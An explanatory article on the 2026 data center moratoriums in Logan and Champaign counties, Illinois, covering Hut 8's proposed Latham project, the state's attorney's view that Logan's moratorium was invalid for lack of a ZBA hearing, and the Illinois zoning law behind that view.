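# The Invalidated Data Center Moratorium in Logan County, Illinois, and the Mahomet Aquifer Dispute in Champaign County

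## What happened in Logan and Champaign counties, and who decides on land use there?

In the spring of 2026, the elected boards of Logan County and Champaign County, in the farm country of central Illinois, each voted for a one-year moratorium on new data centers, which is a temporary halt on accepting, processing or approving land-use applications for them. Champaign County's moratorium covers only large data centers. Its board voted on April 23, under pressure from residents worried about the Mahomet Aquifer, the groundwater beneath the area, and the moratorium runs until April 2027. Logan County's board voted on May 19, but at the end of June residents learned that the county's own legal adviser considered the moratorium invalid because the board had skipped steps required for a zoning change. The county was already processing applications from Hut 8 Corp., a Miami company that wants to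 build a $5 billion data center near the village of Latham.

Bradley Hauge, the Logan County state's attorney, declared the county's moratorium invalid. In Illinois, a state's attorney is the elected county prosecutor and also the county government's lawyer. Hauge gave his conclusion as advice to board members in private on June 18. Illinois Times, a weekly in Springfield, called it a "surprise ruling," which suggests a court decision, but no judge struck down the moratorium. Hauge's advice took effect in practice because the county's zoning office followed it and accepted Hut 8's paperwork. One of the first public reports, WAND-TV's *State's attorney*, appeared on the evening of June 30.

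Champaign County approved its one-year data center moratorium on April 23, more than two months before Logan County's trouble in July, so it was not reacting to Logan. According to IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County Board approves 1-year data center moratorium* (2026), more than a hundred residents came to the meeting to support it. Illinois Times gives the vote as 11–3.

### What a large data center is, and why farm counties attract them

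A data center is a building full of servers, the computers that store and process data for other machines, and the power, cooling and network equipment that keeps them running. Logan County's board borrowed a similar definition from state law when it first paused applications in February 2026, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Logan County Board votes for 60-day data center moratorium* (2026). That definition had no minimum size, while Champaign County set a threshold of 10,000 square feet of processing area. John Hall, Champaign County's planning and zoning director, told WAND-TV that none of the county's four existing data centers exceeded 2,000 square feet, and that a new "hyperscale" one, the industry's term for the largest class, could easily have 50,000.

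Electrical power, measured in megawatts, matters more to the neighbors than floor area. Hut 8 plans 500 megawatts at Latham, which Illinois Times estimates is enough for 300,000 homes or more. Two projects near Joliet are larger still, at 1,800 megawatts each. IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County takes first step towards a one-year data center moratorium* quotes testimony to Champaign's zoning board by Andrew Rehn of the Prairie Rivers Network, an Illinois environmental group. He said the Joliet projects were more than ten times larger than anything now operating in the state.

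Demand for artificial intelligence drives much of this development. Hut 8 began as a cryptocurrency miner and is moving into AI data centers, and in May 2026 it signed a 15-year lease worth at least $9.8 billion for a single site in Texas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). Developers with tenants like that look for places where the grid has spare capacity. Hut 8's project page, *Logan Prairie Data Center*, gives underused high-voltage lines and nearby substations as the company's main reason for choosing Logan County. *Data centers have moved into rural America. So have the concerns* (Cross, 2026) reports that construction is shifting toward rural areas across the country, and that rural residents worry more than city and suburban residents about their electricity costs and the loss of farmland.

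The developer also faces a payment deadline. Ameren, the local utility, would have to upgrade its equipment to serve the site, and Hut 8 would have to start paying for the work within 45 days of Ameren's being ready. In February, Greg Irwin of Hut 8 told the Logan board that the project could survive a 60-day pause but not a 90-day one. When the board chose twelve months in May, Lincoln Daily News' *One-year data center moratorium passes in Logan County* (2026) described the project as over, but Hut 8 filed new applications in late June.

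Residents' objections in Logan County concern electric rates, noise, wells and the loss of good soil. Hut 8 says it would pay for any grid upgrades the project needs and that household bills should not rise because of it. The utility and the regional grid operator must study the connection before the site can draw power. Noise comes largely from cooling equipment. In Aurora, a city west of Chicago, neighbors have complained steadily about the hum of rooftop fans at a CyrusOne data center (Bottar, 2026, *Mahomet ends talks with data center developer after community backlash*). Hut 8 first sought to rezone about 250 acres of farmland, although it says the facility itself would cover 50. It has also promised to repair or reroute any buried field-drainage pipes, known as farm tile, that construction disturbs.

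Servers give off heat, which many data centers remove by evaporating water. Hut 8 proposes closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid through sealed pipes. The company would truck in the cooling water from outside the county and reuse it for four to seven years. It would also take up to about 9,000 gallons a day from local sources for restrooms, sinks and some landscaping. These are the developer's figures for an unbuilt data center, so much depends on whether a permit would make them binding.

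But Hut 8 estimates that its data center would bring in up to $65 million a year in property taxes and about 200 permanent jobs. The Mount Pulaski school district, which covers the site and would normally receive the largest share of the taxes, now collects between $9 million and $10 million a year. The estimate needs some caution because it comes from a study that Hut 8 commissioned, and CyrusOne expected to pay only about $5 million a year for a somewhat larger data center planned in neighboring Sangamon County. Most of the gap presumably comes from construction cost, which Hut 8 puts at ten times CyrusOne's figure. Neither company would explain the difference in cost to Illinois Times. Even a fraction of $65 million would matter in Logan County, where a state prison that employs more than 400 people is due to close. County board member Dale Nelson told WAND-TV (2026) that without new revenue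 the board would have to raise property taxes within a couple of years.

Logan County's board was debating a named project with a specific site, but Champaign County's board had no comparable offer and was setting rules for a project that might come later. As of February, Hall had received no applications, and in October the board stated that no hyperscale developer had approached it.

### Who does what

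An Illinois county zones only its unincorporated area, the land outside any city or village. The county board, the elected body that makes the county's laws, makes the final zoning decisions there. Logan's board has twelve members, all Republicans, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

Most zoning business reaches the county board through a committee of its members, which is the Zoning and Economic Development Committee in Logan and the Environment and Land Use Committee in Champaign. The committee can recommend and amend proposals, but the full board can overrule it. In April, Champaign's committee cut the proposed moratorium from twelve months to nine, and the board restored the twelve months two weeks later. Champaign also has a data center task force, which drafts rules but cannot enact them.

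The zoning board of appeals (ZBA), a separate body of appointed members, holds public hearings on zoning matters and sends the county board a recommendation. Logan County also has a Regional Planning Commission, which reviews applications before the ZBA does. Illinois Times describes the votes of both Logan bodies as nonbinding. Residents and the applicant can still formally make their case at a ZBA hearing before the county board decides.

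The zoning officer is a county employee who receives applications, judges whether they are complete and schedules them. The officer has no vote but does have some informal influence. In December 2025, Logan's zoning officer, Allan Green, by his own account persuaded Hut 8 to withdraw its first request so that the public could learn more about it.

The state's attorney does not vote on zoning either, but Hauge's advice twice determined what the Logan board could consider in one summer. In June, it allowed the board to consider Hut 8's applications. In July, over Hut 8's objection, Hauge found technical mistakes in the applications, and the county took them off its August agendas.

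A village board governs land inside the village and can add land through annexation, so a developer can seek approval from a village instead of the county. Olsen (2026) reported in *End run for data center developer* that in July Hut 8 was asking Latham's village board to annex its site, which would have moved the decision from the county board to the trustees of a village of 350 people. The company offered Latham, whose annual revenue is $291,000, between $8 million and $11 million a year for 15 years. The village president polled the trustees informally and found that the plan would fail. In Champaign County, the county's moratorium does not apply inside the village of Mahomet, so village officials could negotiate with a data center developer until they broke off the talks in October.

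### From filing to final vote

A landowner or developer who wants to build something that the current zoning does not allow can ask for a rezoning, which changes the land's zoning class. Hut 8's site is zoned agricultural, and the company asked Logan County to make it industrial. The alternative is a conditional use, also called a special use. The land stays zoned agricultural, and the county approves one particular facility there, usually with conditions. Green thought a conditional use permit would give the county more say over how Hut 8 operates. The company accepts that the county could enforce such conditions and, in a serious case, revoke the permit. In June 2026, Hut 8 applied for both, with the conditional use as a fallback.

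Hut 8 submitted those applications to the zoning office in late June, and Green deemed them complete on June 29. Following the ordinary route, the Regional Planning Commission was to consider them on August 5 and the ZBA on August 6. Both recommendations would then have gone to the county board, whose next regular meeting was on August 18. The request withdrawn in December had a similar schedule, with the planning commission on January 7, the ZBA on January 8 and a possible final vote on January 15. Under that January schedule, the largest construction project in the county's history could have gone from its first advisory vote to its final binding vote in about a week. Neither filing had reached a final vote by August.

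Unlike either kind of application, a text amendment changes the zoning ordinance itself, and so the rules for every site the new wording covers. Champaign County handled its moratorium as a text amendment, filed as *Case 196-AT-26 Data Center Moratorium* (Champaign County Planning & Zoning, 2026). Minutes of the Champaign County Board's land use committee lay out the planned sequence: a ZBA hearing on March 12 at the earliest, a return to the committee on April 9, and a board vote on April 23. Some committee members worried that a developer might apply during this slower process. Logan County's board passed its moratorium as a motion, without a ZBA hearing, and Hauge objected to the lack of a hearing.

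Champaign County's permanent rules must go through the same process, which IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County officials say they can’t ban data centers* (2026) lists in order as task force, land use committee, ZBA and county board. If the board has not finished by mid-April 2027, when the moratorium expires, developers could begin submitting proposals under the existing ordinance.

### Timeline, December 2025 to October 2026

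Accounts of Logan County's May 19 vote differ. Illinois Times reports 6–4, which was the count on the amendment that lengthened the pause from 90 days to twelve months. Lincoln Daily News reports 6–3 on the final motion, after the board lost its connection to a member attending remotely. The table uses the 6–3 count. The table's last entry comes from IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County Board passes resolution prohibiting tax breaks for data centers* (2026).

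| Date | County | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 23, 2025 | Logan | First details of Hut 8's plan appear in the press | Illinois Times |
| Dec. 29, 2025 | Logan | Hut 8 withdraws its first rezoning request | Illinois Times |
| Jan. 5, 2026 | Logan | Hut 8 presents its plan to the zoning committee | Hut 8 |
| Feb. 19, 2026 | Champaign | County board creates a data center task force | Champaign County Planning & Zoning |
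| Feb. 24, 2026 | Logan | County board approves a 60-day moratorium, 9–2 | Lincoln Daily News |
| March 2026 | Champaign | ZBA holds a hearing and backs a one-year moratorium | IPM Newsroom |
| April 23, 2026 | Champaign | County board adopts the one-year moratorium, 11–3 | Illinois Times |
| May 19, 2026 | Logan | County board approves a one-year moratorium, 6–3 | Lincoln Daily News |
| June 18, 2026 | Logan | State's attorney tells board members the moratorium is not binding | Illinois Times |
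| June 18, 2026 | Logan | Data center zoning ordinance fails, 5–6 | Illinois Times |
| June 29, 2026 | Logan | Zoning officer deems Hut 8's new applications complete | Illinois Times |
| June 30, 2026 | Logan | State's attorney's view of the moratorium becomes public | WAND-TV |
| July 28, 2026 | Logan | Latham cancels its Aug. 3 meeting on annexation | Illinois Times |
| July 31, 2026 | Logan | County announces that Hut 8's applications will not go to the ZBA in August | Illinois Times |
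| August 2026 | Champaign | Board members block a November ballot question on home rule, a broader form of local self-government | Bottar |
| Aug. 31, 2026 | Champaign | Task force hears residents on its draft ordinance | IPM Newsroom |
| Oct. 5, 2026 | Champaign | Village of Mahomet announces the end of talks with a developer | Bottar |
| Oct. 13, 2026 | Champaign | County board rules out tax abatements for hyperscale data centers | IPM Newsroom |

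## Why was Logan County's moratorium declared invalid?

Bradley Hauge, the state's attorney, considered the moratorium invalid because the Logan County Board had voted on it too early. He told Illinois Times by email that any proposed moratorium should first have gone to the zoning board of appeals (ZBA) for an advisory vote, and then to public hearings, before board members considered final passage. Neither step had happened when the board voted on May 19.

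By then board members had been arguing about a pause for three months. They disagreed about how long it should last, whether Hut 8's money was real and what the state legislature might do. Lincoln Daily News covered the main meetings of February, April and May, but its reports don't mention anyone asking whether a pause had to go through the ZBA.

### What Hut 8 promised

Hut 8 chose a site in Laenna Township, about 30 miles northeast of Springfield, for its 500-megawatt, $5 billion data center. The building would cover about a million square feet. The company's promise of $65 million a year dominated the debate. According to Springfield Business Journal, all property owners in Logan County together pay about $55 million a year in property taxes, so Hut 8 would have more than doubled the total.

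Based on the assessment of Meta's data center in DeKalb, in northern Illinois, the Journal estimated a likely yield of $245 million over 15 years, or about $16 million a year. That is a quarter of what Hut 8 promised, but it would still raise the county's total collections by nearly 30 percent. Jennifer Bryant, the county's supervisor of assessments, said Hut 8 had not yet given her enough information for a precise estimate.

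In response, Greg Irwin, a senior vice president of Hut 8, told the board on April 29 that if property taxes came to less than $65 million a year, the company would pay the difference under a "community benefit agreement" with the county. Hut 8 was willing to have this written into its conditional use permit. If the $16 million estimate is right, about $49 million of the $65 million would depend on a contract with Hut 8 rather than on tax law.

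Several board members doubted that such a contract would guarantee the payments. At the May 19 meeting, Lance Conahan, the moratorium's main advocate on the board, said the payments might stop if Hut 8 sold the property or went out of business. Gil Turner, who supported the project, replied that the company had promised to pay even then, and that the total would reach $650 million in ten years. Bob Sanders said that a company called Cresco had agreed to pay into the county's Community Benefit Fund but later stopped, and that the county had done nothing to collect. His example is a stronger argument than a general worry about corporate promises because it concerns how this county handled the same kind of agreement.

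Dale Nelson, the board's vice chairman, thought the arrangement had an advantage because any payment that made up a tax shortfall would go into the Community Benefit Fund, and the county could decide how to spend it. But Irwin had pledged the $65 million to schools and local governments together, and it is unclear from Nelson's version how much of a contractual payment would reach the schools.

Estimates of full-time jobs also varied. Nelson cited 200 positions with an average salary of $100,000. Hut 8 gave a range of 100 to 200 in April, and WAND's *Logan County Board weighs future of Hut 8 moratorium* (2026) put the company's figure at 100 in June. About 1,500 temporary construction jobs would come first.

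### Opponents, unions and a divided board

Two local groups, Sustain Logan County Communities and Logan County Indivisible, led the opposition, and the residents who came to meetings included people on both the left and the right. About 250 people attended Hut 8's presentation at the courthouse on January 5, Illinois Times reported, and most of those who spoke raised concerns. Opponents worried about noise, wells, farmland, electric rates, health hazards and the possibility that more data centers would follow the first. A resident with family near DeKalb told the board that twelve more developers had turned up there after the city approved one. JR Glenn, the board's chairman, thought this was unlikely in Logan County because the substation beside Hut 8's site was the only one of its kind in the county. He conceded that this could change if Ameren built more connection points and the state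 forced counties to accept data centers.

The opponents also distrusted the process. Logan County Indivisible used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain emails between Hut 8 and county officials. In the emails, the company made detailed changes to drafts of the county's data center ordinance. Rachel Stechman, the group's founder, saw the emails as evidence of high-pressure tactics. Nelson answered that anyone may suggest changes to an ordinance, and that the advisory bodies and the county board would consider all suggestions.

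In one of those emails, dated February 23, Irwin warned that if Hut 8's plan failed, a different company would probably build a battery storage facility at or near the site, which would bring a fraction of the jobs and taxes. Board member Keenan Leesman similarly argued at the board's meetings that turning Hut 8 away would not keep the land as it was. From June 1, state law no longer allowed Illinois counties to refuse battery storage facilities that met the state's requirements. Leesman considered batteries the greater environmental worry and said the county would have more control over a data center.

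Building trades unions supported the project because of the construction work it would bring. Riki Dial Jr. of the Mid-America Carpenters Regional Council wrote to board members that data centers were among the fastest-growing parts of the construction industry, and that refusing one would discourage other developers from coming to the county.

It is hard to tell how the county as a whole felt. One resident obtained the emails people sent to board members and counted eight in favor of the data center and the rest against. When another resident said that opponents far outnumbered supporters, circuit clerk Kelly Elias, who said she was neutral, replied that opponents of a project go to meetings and supporters generally stay home. Nelson and Conahan, who disagreed about almost everything else, both wanted to put the question to voters in November.

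Board member Michael DeRoss, who chaired the Zoning and Economic Development Committee, had led the county's evaluation of the project and was leaning toward supporting it. He resigned from the board in the spring after opponents accused him of taking bribes, and he said he had reported a death threat to the sheriff. His departure slowed work on the ordinance, and Nelson became the committee's interim chairman.

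### From 60 days to twelve months

Glenn first proposed a 90-day pause in February. In an interview for Lincoln Daily News' *Proposed moratorium on data centers in Logan County* (2026), he said the board had been waiting to see whether the state would force counties to accept data centers, as it had with wind and solar farms. After hearing Governor J. B. Pritzker's State of the State address, Glenn thought this was less likely. If counties were going to set their own rules, Logan County had reason to slow down and get its questions answered.

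The board amended the proposed moratorium on February 24. Kevin Knauer wanted it to last 180 days, long enough to outlast the legislative session, but the board rejected that 4–7. After Irwin warned that 90 days would kill the project, members voted 10–1 to shorten the pause to 60 days, Lincoln Daily News reported. The final motion passed 9–2. The two no votes came from Turner, who favored the project, and Sanders, who had cast the only vote against shortening the pause.

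The motion also called for the county to hire the Springfield law firm Brown, Hay & Stephens to advise on the data center ordinance, and to bring in an independent expert to report on matters such as water and electricity use. The county hired the law firm, but Conahan said in May that the promised study "never came to fruition," according to Illinois Times. In the motion, the board sought the firm's advice on the permanent ordinance but not on the moratorium itself.

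The 60 days ran out in late April. Residents pressed for an extension, but on April 29, before a crowd of about 100, the board voted unanimously to send the matter back to committee. Nelson asked whether the county needed a stopgap until the next regular meeting. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Logan County Board Sends Data Center Moratorium Back to Committee* (2026), Glenn said no, because Hut 8 would have to apply for a rezoning, and the ZBA would have to give public notice and hold a hearing. These steps had to happen before Hut 8 could get a building permit. Seven weeks later, Hauge told the board that its moratorium should have gone through the ZBA as well.

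On May 13 the county board's Zoning and Economic Development Committee heard a presentation from Hut 8 and voted to recommend a new 90-day moratorium. WAND-TV misleadingly attributed the vote to the "Logan County Zoning Board," though the ZBA did not cast it. The radio station WYMG republished the story as *Logan County approves 90-day moratorium on large data centers amid resident concerns* (2026), a misleading headline because the committee had only made a recommendation. Lincoln Daily News' *May Workshop Meeting* (2026) had announced the session the day before as a special committee meeting, with the expired moratorium on its agenda.

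The ZBA had met on May 7 to discuss the data center ordinance, which may have added to the confusion. Because of the mistake, a reader of the WAND-TV story could conclude that the ZBA had already endorsed a moratorium, and Hauge's objection would then make no sense.

The full board considered the 90-day proposal on May 19, with Glenn absent and Nelson presiding. Conahan immediately moved to extend it to twelve months, the length he said other counties were choosing, and the audience applauded. Turner proposed instead that the pause last only until the county passed a data center ordinance, but his proposal failed 4–6. Conahan's motion passed 6–4, with Leesman, Nelson, Turner and Kathy Schmidt opposed.

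The final motion passed 6–3 after the board lost its remote connection to Schmidt. She had opposed the longer pause, so she would probably have cast a fourth no vote.

Leesman asked what the county would do with the twelve months. Conahan replied that several members would soon leave the board and that the county still had not done its study. He seems to have wanted the next board to have a say. Public comment came only after the vote.

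### How the moratorium came apart in June

The county continued to work on its data center ordinance, which Nelson told WAND would set rules for data centers approved after the moratorium ended and replace formal rezoning with a permit system. Unlike the moratorium, which the county adopted that same spring, these permanent rules went through the ZBA. Lincoln Daily News' *June Zoning and Economic Development Committee Meeting* (2026) lists six ZBA recommendations that the committee considered on June 1, including a minimum distance of 1,500 feet from residential properties instead of the draft's 500. The committee removed the minimum and left the distance to be decided for each permit.

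Hut 8 still appeared to be gone. At a special board meeting on June 4, zoning officer Allan Green said the company had lost its contract with Ameren because of the moratorium and would have to wait two years to reapply. Glenn said he knew of no new application. Lincoln Daily News' *Special Regular Board meeting* (2026) also describes a resident asking why the board was rushing to finish the ordinance when it had a year. Members put off their vote that night because they wanted more legal advice.

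Officials then announced that the state prison, Logan Correctional Center, would close. Nelson began to speak openly about reconsidering the moratorium and told WAND that the $65 million could pay for tax relief. Stechman said residents felt "betrayed" because the twelve months were meant for studies and more public comment on the ordinance. Hut 8 told the station that it was disappointed by the moratorium but respected the board's authority.

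The argument became public at a board workshop on June 15. Turner said the county needed an ordinance in place before it could lift the moratorium. Conahan said the year was meant for getting the ordinance right and called the committee's haste "backhanded, underhanded business." He complained again that nobody had started the study. Nelson replied that the county did not know what to study. He had reached that conclusion after meeting with some supporters of Hut 8, whom he did not name.

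Hauge attended the meeting where members argued over whether to lift the moratorium. Lincoln Daily News' *June Workshop Meeting report* (2026) describes him explaining a transfer of opioid settlement money but mentions no comment from him on whether the moratorium was valid.

Hut 8 raised the issue the next day, June 16. Nelson, who was leaning toward the project, told Illinois Times that the company emailed county officials, arguing that the board had improperly approved the moratorium and that it was not binding. He said Hut 8 also threatened legal action if the county continued to enforce it. The board's next move is consistent with his account. When members met on June 18, they went into closed session to discuss "probable, imminent or pending litigation." Hauge joined them for about 50 minutes and told them the moratorium was not legally binding.

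Lincoln Daily News' *Logan County Board regular June meeting* (2026) shows that residents had already heard about Hut 8's objections to the moratorium. During the public part of the meeting, Amanda Maxheimer, a founder of Sustain Logan County Communities, mentioned a rumor that Hut 8 was saying the moratorium might be unenforceable. She said the company was threatening to sue, which no board member had told the public, and contrasted this with its earlier assurance that it respected the board's authority. Another speaker said the county should not do business with a company that threatens legal action. Residents seem not to have known that the county's own lawyer agreed with Hut 8.

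The board then voted on the data center ordinance, which would have required studies of noise, light, water use and other effects before the county granted a permit. The county would have chosen the consultant, and the developer would have paid. The board passed all five amendments Leesman proposed, most of which tightened the rules. One lowered the size at which the ordinance applied from 20 megawatts to 10. Another restored a minimum distance of 500 feet and let the board require more. The amended ordinance still failed, 5–6.

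Lincoln Daily News' *Logan County Board Votes Down Data Center Ordinance* (2026) names the six who voted no: Conahan, Knauer, Sanders, Hannah Fitzpatrick, Joseph Kuhlman and Jim Wessbecher. The same six had voted for the twelve-month moratorium in May. Nelson had hoped that Hauge's advice would persuade some of them to pass the ordinance, so that the county would have protections when Hut 8 applied. It did not, and the county was left with no rules written for data centers and, in Hauge's view, no enforceable moratorium.

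The six may have had reasons other than disbelief in Hauge's advice. The ordinance would have let a developer skip rezoning, and Glenn had told a resident in April that if a company met all of the county's guidelines, the board could not "change the rules in the middle of the game" and refuse it. So to an opponent, even a strict ordinance could make approval easier. Some residents also found the draft too weak. Supporters of the ordinance thought it was more dangerous to have no specific rules. Glenn had said in February that without an ordinance, a developer would need only rezoned land and a building permit. Nelson believed that Hut 8 might still agree to limits on noise and water use, but that the county had given up some of its leverage.

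Hut 8 submitted its applications in late June. In its rezoning request, the company argued that agricultural zoning "imposes a financial hardship on the property owner" and limits the taxes and jobs the land can bring to the county. As an alternative, it asked for a conditional use permit, saying the data center's noise, odor, traffic and appearance would have no operational impact on neighboring farmland. This went further than its April statement that it would meet and exceed noise regulations, since a facility can comply with a noise limit and still be audible next door.

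On Hauge's advice, the zoning office accepted the paperwork and prepared for public hearings. Green deemed the applications complete on June 29. WAND-TV reported Hauge's position the next evening, twelve days after he gave it to the board. Illinois Times published a fuller account on July 2.

### What Hauge's objection covered

In his explanation to Illinois Times, Hauge objected to the procedure. He did not say that twelve months was too long or that a county may never pause data center applications. By that reasoning, the board could have sent a new moratorium to the ZBA, held hearings and voted again. Champaign County's moratorium had gone through a ZBA hearing before the county adopted it in April. But Logan County would have needed time to do the same, and Hut 8 filed within days of Hauge's advice.

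Hauge's point was that the board could not skip the ZBA hearing. Opponents of the data center had filled meeting after meeting since January, and residents spoke for more than two hours on April 29. But the comments that night came after the board had sent the question back to committee, and those on May 19 came after the final vote. A ZBA hearing would have come before the vote and given board members a recommendation to consider. It would also have given Hut 8 and the unions a formal chance to argue against a pause. The hearing might well have changed nothing, since both sides had already made their arguments many times.

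The same reasoning appears to apply to the first moratorium. The board adopted that 60-day pause in February without an advisory vote from the ZBA, and Hauge's statement covered "any proposed moratorium." Illinois Times asked him why he had not ruled it invalid at the time, and he did not respond.

A likely explanation is that nobody with a stake in the outcome had complained. Hut 8 had withdrawn its first application in December, so the February pause delayed no pending application, and Irwin had told the board that the project could probably survive 60 days. The twelve-month moratorium, however, threatened to end the project. This would account for Hut 8's silence in February, but not for the county's own lawyer raising no objection in either February or May. Hauge missed the May 19 meeting, but four weeks passed between that vote and Hut 8's email. The order of events suggests that the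 email prompted his review, but it does not show that the threat of a lawsuit determined his conclusion.

### Who was at fault

Nelson told Illinois Times that he did not blame Hauge and that the board members who backed the moratorium should have checked with the state's attorney beforehand. This criticism has some merit, since county officials consulted Hauge on other zoning matters. In the same period, for example, Green had asked him whether a wind farm developer could receive partial permits. Conahan's amendment, which extended the moratorium from 90 days to twelve months, came from the floor on the night of the vote and left little time for legal review.

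But Hauge objected to the moratorium's not having gone to the ZBA, not to its length. The 90-day version on the agenda that night, which came from the committee Nelson chaired, had not gone to the ZBA either. It would have had the same defect if the board had passed it unchanged. Nelson's criticism therefore applies to his own committee as much as to Conahan and his allies.

Maxheimer blamed the county as a whole. "The county does not seem to have the resources to navigate through this," she told Illinois Times, and she called the loss of the moratorium "the biggest punch to the gut." Other opponents agreed with her that rural counties were unprepared to regulate such a fast-growing industry. Events in Logan County give that complaint some support. The board's members are part-time and receive a small stipend per meeting, their zoning chairman had quit, and the study they had ordered in February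 did not exist. Hut 8 had staff who could mark up the county's draft ordinance and, if Nelson's account is right, find the flaw in its moratorium before the county's own lawyer pointed it out.

The opponents said they would keep fighting the project. By July 6, county leaders were again considering new ordinances and a possible public vote, this time with Hut 8's applications already pending, according to WAND's *Logan County leaders revisit data center rules*.

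## Does Illinois law support the state's attorney's reading?

Illinois law supports Hauge's conclusion well, though no court decision settles it. A county may not amend its zoning rules without a public hearing before the ZBA, and Logan County's board held none. Illinois judges have refused several times to enforce moratoriums adopted without the required steps, but those cases involved cities and villages. A 2021 appeal from Logan County also suggests that a judge might have declined to examine the missed steps.

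### Why a county needs the state's permission

Article VII of the Illinois Constitution gives some local governments home rule, the power to act on almost anything that concerns their own affairs unless the state limits them. Municipalities with more than 25,000 people have it automatically, and smaller ones can adopt it by referendum. A county can have it only if it has an elected chief executive, and Cook County has long been the only home rule county. Other counties, including Logan, have only the powers that the Constitution and state statutes grant them.

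Illinois courts have held that home rule includes zoning, so a home rule city can depart from the steps in the state's zoning statutes. Logan County's board must follow those steps because its zoning power comes from section 5-12001 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Counties Code* (2005), which lets county boards regulate the location and use of structures for purposes such as public health, safety and the protection of property values. The Code has no separate procedure for moratoriums, so a county has to adopt one under its ordinary zoning power.

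### What the amendment procedure requires

Section 5-12014, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment of regulations and districts*, sets the rules for changing a county's zoning, in wording that dates from 2013. A county board may amend its zoning by ordinance or resolution, but not "without a hearing before the board of appeals." The county must publish notice in a local newspaper at least 15 days before the hearing. A text amendment then needs a simple majority of the elected county board members.

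Opponents of an amendment can make it harder to pass. If 5 percent of the county's landowners sign a written protest, the amendment needs votes from three quarters of all board members. A formal objection from the nearest municipality with its own zoning has the same effect, and one from a township with a plan commission can too.

Logan County's *Zoning Ordinance* (2022, with amendments up to June 2021), rather than state law, requires the ZBA to make a recommendation. Under section 13.3, the zoning officer must send a proposed amendment to the Regional Planning Commission. The ZBA then holds its hearing and makes a recommendation, which the county board must consider before it votes.

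Hauge was right about both missing steps. State law requires the hearing, and the county cannot waive it. The county itself added the advisory vote requirement. Illinois Times describes his email as putting the advisory vote before the public hearings, but under the ordinance the ZBA hears the public first and then votes.

Logan County officials had examined these rules before. Lincoln Daily News' *Public hearing introduces Logan County zoning language modernization* describes a 2015 proposal to replace the ordinance's language on amendments with the text of the state statute, including the three-quarters vote required after a protest.

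The May 19 vote may have had another defect, which Hauge did not mention in his public explanation. The moratorium received six votes on a board with twelve seats. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *1940 LLC v. The County of McHenry* (2012), an appellate court read section 5-12014 as requiring votes from more than half of all board members, so a McHenry County rezoning that needed 13 votes failed with 11. The statute sets the same threshold for text amendments.

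By that count, Logan's moratorium needed seven votes if all twelve seats are included. But DeRoss had resigned by then, and Lincoln Daily News lists ten members present and only the chairman absent. That makes eleven members, so a majority would be six. Even with a proper hearing, whether the moratorium had enough votes would have depended on whether the vacant seat counted. The February moratorium passed 9–2, which was enough either way.

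### Is a pause on applications an amendment?

Hauge's public explanation was brief, so the legal argument here is a reconstruction. The ordinance gives the zoning officer duties toward anyone who applies. He "shall" refer a rezoning request or a conditional use application to the planning commission, and the ordinance defines "shall" as mandatory. A moratorium that stops him from accepting applications suspends those duties. Suspending them, even for a year, changes what the ordinance requires and therefore amends it. Because the board did this without a ZBA hearing, the moratorium has no legal force.

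The claim most open to dispute is that suspending an ordinance amounts to amending it. The Illinois Appellate Court's decision in *Gary-Wheaton Bank v. Village of Lombard* (1980) supports it. In 1978, Lombard's trustees voted by motion to stop issuing building permits in one part of the village. They later extended the moratorium by another motion, and the owners of a site there sued for their permits.

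The judges found the extension too vague, because nobody could tell exactly what land lay in "the northwest corner" of the village. They added that a precise version would also have failed, because the extension suspended the zoning ordinance and a village cannot do that by motion. They quoted an earlier decision about Oak Lawn, another Chicago suburb, whose trustees had informally barred new restaurants without following the notice and hearing rules in state law or their own ordinance.

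Logan's board also acted by motion and skipped a hearing that both state law and its own ordinance required. The missing hearing is the more serious problem. The form of the vote matters less than it did in Lombard because the statute for counties allows amendments by resolution, although Logan's own ordinance mentions only amendment "by ordinance."

A better argument for the moratorium is that Hut 8 had no right to build. The owners in Lombard had a court-approved settlement that entitled them to permits once the moratorium ended, but Hut 8 needed the county board to rezone its land or grant a conditional use, and the board could refuse. A lawyer defending the moratorium could argue that if the board may reject every data center, it may also announce that it will consider none for a year.

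This argument has some force, but the moratorium took away a process that the ordinance gives applicants. Even a developer who is likely to be refused gets a public hearing and a recommendation from the ZBA, and then a decision from the board. The board could have voted no at the end of that process, but nothing in the ordinance allows the zoning officer to keep an application from starting it.

### Could the board simply have told its staff to wait?

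The Illinois Appellate Court ruled in 1958 that Park Ridge, a city northwest of Chicago, had no power to impose a very similar pause. After an oil company applied to build a filling station on land where the zoning allowed one, the city council passed a resolution in 1956 that set up a study of filling stations and ordered the building department to refuse permits for them in the meantime. The court added that an ordinance would have been no better unless the council followed the full procedure for zoning changes. The case bears on a defense that the board's supporters might raise, that it did not change the ordinance and only told the zoning office to hold off for a while.

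A short time limit did not make a moratorium valid either. In 1966 the trustees of River Forest, another suburb, adopted an ordinance that suspended building permits for three months while the village considered a zoning change. They gave no notice and held no hearing, and the courts declared the ordinance void. Logan's February moratorium was not much shorter, at 60 days.

Temporary rules have survived in court when they did more than pause activity. In the 1970s the city of Champaign adopted an interim sign ordinance while it worked on a permanent one. The Illinois Appellate Court upheld it against a supermarket chain, distinguishing it from a moratorium because it set actual limits on the size of signs. Champaign also had home rule, so the decision offers little help to a county without it. Neighboring Urbana took a more cautious route when it considered a moratorium on development in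 one of its zoning districts, and its minutes list the proposal as a text amendment with a public hearing (City of Urbana, 2003).

Federal judges have disagreed about a pause that didn't involve zoning. In July 1982 a Chicago commissioner stopped processing applications to transfer taxicab licenses because a new ordinance was pending. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered the city to resume, but the federal appeals court put that order on hold, according to the district court's later opinion in *Flower Cab Co. v. Petitte* (1987). That leaves some room to argue that officials may briefly wait for a pending rule, but it doesn't help much to justify a twelve-month pause that had no finished rule behind it.

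Some counties have used staff-level pauses anyway. Direct Message News' *Lake County, Illinois just froze data center applications across every unincorporated township* (2026) reports that Lake County, north of Chicago, began with a 120-day "administrative deferral" and replaced it in September with a formal eight-month freeze. Unlike Logan County, where a developer was waiting, Lake County had received no proposals from developers, so nobody had much reason to challenge the deferral.

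The closest Illinois decision involving a county is *Westerheide v. Obernueferman* (1972), an Appellate Court case about apartments in St. Clair County. The judges repeated the Park Ridge rule that a local government can change its zoning only through the procedure in state law, and they did not suggest that counties were different. But St. Clair County had held public hearings on its new zoning and won on other grounds, so the case supports Hauge but doesn't settle the question.

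### Would a judge have looked at the missed steps?

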